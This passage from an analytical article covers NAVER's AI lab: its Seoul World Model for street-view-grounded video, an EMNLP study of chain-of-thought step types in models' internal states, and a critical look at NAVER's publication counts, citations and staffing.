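Each of these papers had only one or two authors from the lab. NAVER described the centre that the lab belonged to as dedicated to AI safety, but safety was a fairly small part of the lab's research. The lab's list for 2026, which covers conferences in the first half of the year, has 16 papers, and only the one on unlearning is plainly about safety. Half are about how people use technology, including papers on a journal for autistic adolescents and a chatbot that stores the knowledge of university research groups.

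### Research at headquarters, sales at NAVER Cloud

According to Lee Na-yeon, there was a clear division of labour between the lab and NAVER Cloud by October 2026. The lab concentrated on medium- and long-term research and on publishing papers. NAVER Cloud developed models for particular industries and sold AI to business customers.

In March that year, NAVER Cloud agreed to develop models for defence and manufacturing with Konan Technology, another Korean company. In June it released HyperCLOVA X Seed 4B, a small model that can run on drones and tactical vehicles. In September the science ministry chose NAVER Cloud to lead development of a cybersecurity model. The lab, meanwhile, was recruiting interns to study systems that predict how a scene will change when a robot or vehicle acts.

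NAVER Cloud still published research. Han Jeong-ho (2026), in *팀네이버, 세계적 AI 학회 'EMNLP'서 논문 24편 채택* ("Team NAVER has 24 papers accepted at the global AI conference EMNLP"), described several of its studies. One examined why language models become worse at following instructions when they gain the ability to process images. Another used English texts to create Korean training data for reasoning about medicine and security. Both started from problems that NAVER Cloud faces in building its models. The lab's study at the same conference, on how reasoning appears inside other companies' models, was much further from a product.

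The two groups also sometimes worked together. *Peri-LN* (ICML 2025), a study of a basic component of language models, had several authors from NAVER Cloud and one from the lab.

### A video model of Seoul

The lab's best-known project of 2026 is probably the Seoul World Model, which generates video of journeys through the real city. A world model is an AI system that predicts how a scene will look as a camera moves or something in the scene changes. Most such video models show imaginary places. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding World Simulation Models in a Real-World Metropolis*, built theirs to look up street photographs taken near the requested location and use them to guide the video. The model generates the video in stretches, each continuing from the last.

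The abstract of the ICML version, *Seoul World Model*, lists several difficulties with this design, and The Decoder's *Naver's Seoul World Model uses actual Street View data* describes how the researchers dealt with them. One difficulty is that photographs include cars and pedestrians that happened to be there, which the model shouldn't copy into a new scene. The researchers used recordings of the same places at different times so that the model learned to separate permanent features, such as buildings, from passing objects.

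Second, the photographs came from cameras mounted on vehicles, so they covered a limited range of routes and angles. Simulated videos filled in some of the missing views. Third, small errors build up over a long video because each new stretch carries over the mistakes of the one before. To limit this, the model also looks up a photograph from further along the route and uses it as an anchor. For example, if the video is moving down a street towards a crossroads, a real photograph of the crossroads gives the model a fixed reference point, even if the last few seconds have drifted slightly.

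NAVER supplied 1.2 million of its street-view images for the project. The Decoder reported that the model beat six recent video world models on visual quality and consistency over time. It also worked in Busan and in Ann Arbor, in the United States, without additional training. Ann Arbor is the harder test because its streets look much less like Seoul's. The model can also add imaginary events to real streets, such as a burning vehicle or a monster.

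Six of the 13 authors listed the lab as an affiliation, and the joint first authors were at KAIST. Only Yun and Jin-Hwa Kim listed Seoul National University's AI institute, and both also worked at the lab, so the university's part was smaller than the usual description of a three-way collaboration suggests.

In the CLOVA years, NAVER mostly presented research as a way to improve its services. With the Seoul World Model, a service instead supplied the data for research whose main uses may lie outside NAVER's existing business, in robots and self-driving vehicles. The internships advertised in October were for the next step, a model that responds to actions and control signals. These uses require such a model because a robot needs to predict what will happen if it turns left, as well as what the street looks like.

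### Stages of reasoning inside a language model

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader can usually tell whether a given passage is planning, recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang et al., 2026), the lab's study for EMNLP 2026, investigated whether the model's internal state also differs between these kinds of step. Four of the six authors were at the lab, where the first author, from KAIST, did the work as an intern.

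They defined eight kinds of step, based on the stages in George Pólya's 1945 book *How to Solve It*. Understanding a problem, for example, includes extracting the given facts and turning them into formal expressions. Carrying out a plan includes recall, deduction, algebra and arithmetic. They collected solutions to math problems from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B, and kept 500 to 700 correct ones for each model and dataset. GPT-5 then labelled the steps.

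A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. Jeong and colleagues compressed these lists to seven numbers per step, choosing the combinations that best separated the eight kinds. For each kind of step *c*, they then calculated a direction and a score:

$$d_c = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_{\neg c}}{\lVert \mu_c - \mu_{\neg c} \rVert}, \qquad a(i,c) = z_i \cdot d_c$$

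*μ*<sub>c</sub> is the average position of the training steps of kind *c*, *μ*<sub>¬c</sub> is the average of all the others, and *z*<sub>i</sub> is the position of a new step. A high score *a* means the new step lies far in the direction typical of *c*.

To simplify the calculation, suppose each step has two numbers instead of seven, with arithmetic steps averaging (3, 1) and all other steps averaging (0, −3). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new step at (2, 1) scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 and one at (−1, 0) scores −0.6, so the first looks much more like arithmetic.

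The main measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen step of the right kind scores higher than a randomly chosen step of another kind. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The separation was strongest in the middle layers. An obvious objection is that the method might only be detecting telltale words, such as "therefore" before a final answer, or the fact that planning tends to come early. Jeong and colleagues therefore trained simpler classifiers on the words or the position alone. These are the average AUROC scores for two of the models:

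| Information used | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the solution | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| Words alone | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| Internal state | 0.937 | 0.899 |

The internal state did best, but the words alone also did well. For Qwen2.5-7B, the internal state's advantage was only 0.041. A second test, of words that occur in two different kinds of step, makes the result more convincing. In Qwen3-8B, the representations of the same word were mostly mixed together in the early layers, then gradually separated by kind of step in the middle layers.

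In another experiment, Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a step from drawing on the 30 tokens before it. The token's score for the correct kind of step fell, which is evidence that the preceding text helps cause this pattern in the model's internal state. They did not test whether changing the pattern would change how the model reasons.

The patterns also held when the model made mistakes. In solutions with wrong final answers, steps containing a factual error had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.971 for similar steps without one. Because the model's internal patterns look much the same even when it does arithmetic incorrectly, the method is a poor error detector on its own, though the small drop in AUROC might be useful in combination with other signals.

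The labels are a weak point because human annotators checked only 84 of them, and GPT-5 matched the majority human label in 64 cases, or 76.2%. All the main tests also used mathematical or theorem-based problems, which have unusually distinct steps. Planning a trip or writing a program might not divide into steps as clearly.

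## What the figures on papers and staff show

NAVER mostly measures its research by the number of papers accepted at the most selective AI conferences. In December 2023 it published totals for itself and NAVER Cloud: 29 papers in 2019, 46 in 2020, 72 in 2021, 107 in 2022 and 93 in 2023, or 347 in all. Annual output grew 3.7-fold from 2019 to 2022, then fell by 13% in 2023. NAVER still described an "increasing trend", citing about 100 papers in each of the last two years.

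According to NAVER Cloud's *Up-to-date Publications*, a list that runs from 2017 to part of 2025, the fall in 2023 came from CVPR, ICLR and NeurIPS, where papers dropped from 35 to 20. Papers at ACL rose from 2 to 11, but the total for all the language conferences on the list only went from 18 to 20, partly because NAACL had five papers in 2022 and none in 2023. The rise at ACL therefore mostly doesn't reflect a turn towards language models.

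### Five totals for 2021

The growth rate depends on whose papers count. For 2021 alone, NAVER has published five totals:

- 66 papers from CLOVA, in NAVER's review of that year
- 69, the figure NAVER used for comparison in January 2023
- 72, in the December 2023 series
- 112, including the search division, Papago, NAVER LABS Europe and LINE
- 186, including journals, workshops and research competitions as well

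The largest total is 2.8 times the smallest. The 107 papers of 2022 were an increase of 49% over 72 papers in 2021, or 55% if the earlier count is 69. A comparison with 66 gives an increase of 62%, but it isn't fair, because the 107 include the search division and the 66 don't. A comparison with 112 gives a fall of 4%, but only because the 2022 figure leaves out LINE and NAVER LABS Europe.

The 55% growth figure may also be slightly too high. In its January 2023 announcement, NAVER compared the 69 papers both with the 107 and with the "more than 100" from CLOVA and Papago alone, without the search division. If the 69 also left out the search division, growth was probably closer to 50%. NAVER did not explain why the 69 later became 72.

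Counts also vary for a single conference. NAVER counted 12 CLOVA papers at ICLR 2022, but a year later its count for that conference was 13. It reported 17 when it included papers from affiliates such as LINE and NAVER LABS Europe.

So NAVER's output did grow by roughly half in 2022, on any reasonably consistent count. The exact percentage means little.

### NAVER's output after 2023

NAVER's series stops in 2023, but the NAVER Cloud list continues. Its conference counts add up to 97 papers for 2022, 90 for 2023 (though the heading gives 89) and 81 for 2024. The counts for 2022 and 2023 are slightly lower than the totals NAVER announced, so the 2024 count isn't directly comparable with the official series. Within the list, the count fell by 7% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

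The list has only 31 papers for 2025, with no entries yet for EMNLP, NeurIPS or Interspeech. Ten more papers appear only on NAVER AI Lab's own list, which brings the total to at least 41. The real number is probably much higher, since NAVER Cloud's papers from the second half of the year are missing.

NAVER reports a total of over 450 papers "as of 2025" on its CLOVA website, but does not say which teams or years the total covers. Adding 81 and 31 to the official 347 gives 459, so the total probably continues the same series to about the middle of 2025.

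The 2026 figures are for Team NAVER, the company's name for itself and its affiliates. Han reported 6 papers at ICML, 23 at ECCV and 24 at EMNLP. Jeong Seung-won (2026), in *팀네이버, ECCV 2026에 논문 23편 게재... 비전 AI 글로벌 기술력 입증* ("Team NAVER publishes 23 papers at ECCV 2026, proving its global technology in vision AI"), gave the same number for ECCV, a computer vision conference held every two years. Here they are next to the NAVER Cloud list's figures for earlier years:

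| Conference | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 (Team NAVER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| ECCV | 13 | not held | 11 | 23 |
| EMNLP | 9 | 8 | 6 | 24 |

The 24 EMNLP papers include those from NAVER LABS Europe, which the NAVER Cloud list mostly leaves out, so the apparent fourfold increase since 2024 does not compare the same units. The ECCV figure may have the same problem. Some of the rise could be real, but measuring it would require a breakdown by unit. The three conferences add up to 53 papers, but this is not an annual total because it leaves out CVPR, ICLR, CHI and others.

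### The lab's own papers

None of these totals is for the lab alone. The best evidence of its output is NAVER AI Lab's publication list, which starts in 2023. The count below treats each numbered entry as one paper, in the year the lab lists it, regardless of how many of its authors worked elsewhere. It includes papers from industry tracks and from "Findings", a second tier of publication at language conferences.

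The 2022 count includes papers from the NAVER Cloud list that name at least one author from the lab and are among the 97 conference places given in the list's heading. The list seldom marks lab authors for 2021 and earlier, and it mixes in preprints and workshop papers, so there is no good estimate for the lab's first full year.

| Year | Lab papers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 67 | |
| 2023 | 57 | −15% |
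| 2024 | 49 | −14% |
| 2025 | 29 | −41% |
| 2026, to June | 16 | |

The lab took part in 69% of the papers on the NAVER Cloud list in 2022 and about 60% in 2024, though taking part can mean that only one author out of ten was from the lab.

Some of these papers may not belong in the count. One 2025 paper has only NAVER Cloud and outside authors, and another has no authors listed. Without them, the total for 2025 would be 27. Two 2024 papers count only because of Sungdong Kim, whom both the lab and NAVER Cloud list as on their staff. These doubtful cases are much too few to explain the decline. The lab may also have left some 2025 papers off its list, which would make the decline look steeper than it was.

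Joint papers make a much bigger difference. Only six of the 49 papers in 2024, and two of the 29 in 2025, list nobody from outside the lab. One way to allow for this is to give the lab a fraction of each paper:

$$\text{lab credit} = \sum_{\text{papers}} \frac{\text{authors at the lab}}{\text{all authors}}$$

If each paper is counted by the share of its authors who were at the lab, *Peri-LN*, with one lab author out of ten, adds 0.1, and *Masking meets Supervision*, with all four at the lab, adds 1. On this measure the lab produced about 20 papers in 2024 and about 9 in 2025, leaving out the paper with no listed authors. The method is crude, since it gives a first author who did most of the work the same credit as an adviser. But the lab's total fell by about half, so the way joint papers are counted doesn't fully explain the decline.

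The lab's output in 2025 also relied heavily on two people. Young-Ho Kim, who studies how people use technology, co-wrote nine of the 29 papers, and Sangdoo Yun co-wrote eight others. Kim co-wrote all 16 of the lab's papers in 2025 and 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Papers at CHI and CSCW, a related conference, rose from 11% of the lab's list in 2023 to 28% in 2025, mainly because the lab had fewer papers elsewhere. The number at these two conferences rose only from six to eight.

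### Citations, a ranking and awards

Citations are a better sign of influence than the number of papers, because other researchers decide what to cite. Using Google Scholar, NAVER reported more than 8,000 citations in 2022, more than 10,000 in 2023 and over 30,000 in total by the end of 2023. By 2025 the total was more than 47,000.

It is unclear which papers these figures cover. In January 2023 NAVER wrote as if the papers published in 2022 had received the 8,000 citations within that year, which would be about 75 each. More likely, the figure also includes citations in 2022 to all of NAVER's earlier work. Likewise, the average of about 86 citations per paper (30,000 divided by 347) is correct only if all the citations are to those 347 papers.

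Citations are also spread unevenly across papers, which an average doesn't show. A few widely used methods, such as CutMix, can keep the total rising for years after a group starts publishing less, and NAVER's annual citations rose in 2023 while its output fell. A citation doesn't show that a paper is right, and papers on popular subjects are cited more. The figures are even weaker evidence about the lab itself, since they combine its work with that of its predecessor and other NAVER teams.

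NAVER also cited a ranking by Zeta Alpha, an AI research platform, which placed it sixth among AI companies for 2022, ahead of Google and Intel. NAVER described the measure as "the percentage of top 100 papers in research influence", which probably means the share of each company's papers that were among the year's 100 most influential.

Such a measure favours companies that publish less. A company with one of its 100 papers in the top 100 would score 1% and rank above a company with 15 of its 2,000 papers there, which would score 0.75%. If Zeta Alpha used a total close to NAVER's 107, each paper in the top 100 would have added about 0.9 percentage points, and one or two papers could have decided NAVER's place. The ranking is decent evidence that NAVER had at least one very influential paper for its size, but it doesn't show that NAVER's research was better or more influential than Google's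 overall.

Awards are a better measure of quality, though only for individual papers. At CHI 2023, a study of CLOVA CareCall, an AI service that telephones older people living alone, won a best-paper award, which NAVER said placed it in the top 1%. One of its four authors was at the lab. In 2025, when the lab's output fell sharply, *AACessTalk*, on helping autistic children who speak very little to communicate with their parents, won another best-paper award at CHI. *KVzip*, on reducing the memory that language models need for long texts, was chosen for an oral presentation at NeurIPS. So the lab could still produce excellent work despite the drop in output, although both papers were joint projects with only one author from the lab.

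### Students and international partners

NAVER officials credited about 40% of 2021 papers to student internships and about 25% to collaborations with international research groups. The December 2021 announcement doesn't make clear whether these percentages refer to a total of 66, 112 or 186 papers. Depending on the total, internships would account for about 26, 45 or 74 papers, and international collaborations for about 17, 28 or 47.

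Adding the two shares could count some papers twice, because an intern's paper could also have an author abroad. The remaining 60% isn't all staff work, since professors and students can contribute without an internship.

Neither percentage measures quality. An intern's paper has to pass the same review as anyone else's, and StarGAN came largely from an internship. The 40% shows that NAVER's output depended heavily on how many students it could attract and supervise. If it took fewer interns, it could publish fewer papers even if its permanent researchers were just as productive. The 25% shows that NAVER collaborated with researchers abroad, but not how much each side contributed or whether the resulting papers were any better.

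### Staff numbers

There appears to be no public headcount series for Clova AI Research or the lab. The careers pages of NAVER and NAVER Cloud give no staff numbers. In January 2024, The Asia Business Daily reported that Ha led a team of about 100. Ha headed both the Future AI Center and NAVER Cloud's AI Innovation Center, so the team could belong to either or both. Neither this figure nor the similar one for the joint centre at Seoul National University is a headcount for the lab.

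The publication lists don't show how many people worked at the lab, because they leave out staff who didn't publish that year and include interns and professors with part-time positions. One possible sign of turnover is that Sanghyuk Chun, who co-wrote eight of the lab's papers in 2024, doesn't appear as an author on the 2025 list. Departures or changes of role may explain part of the fall from 49 papers to 29, but without staff numbers it is impossible to tell whether the lab had shrunk or its researchers were publishing less.
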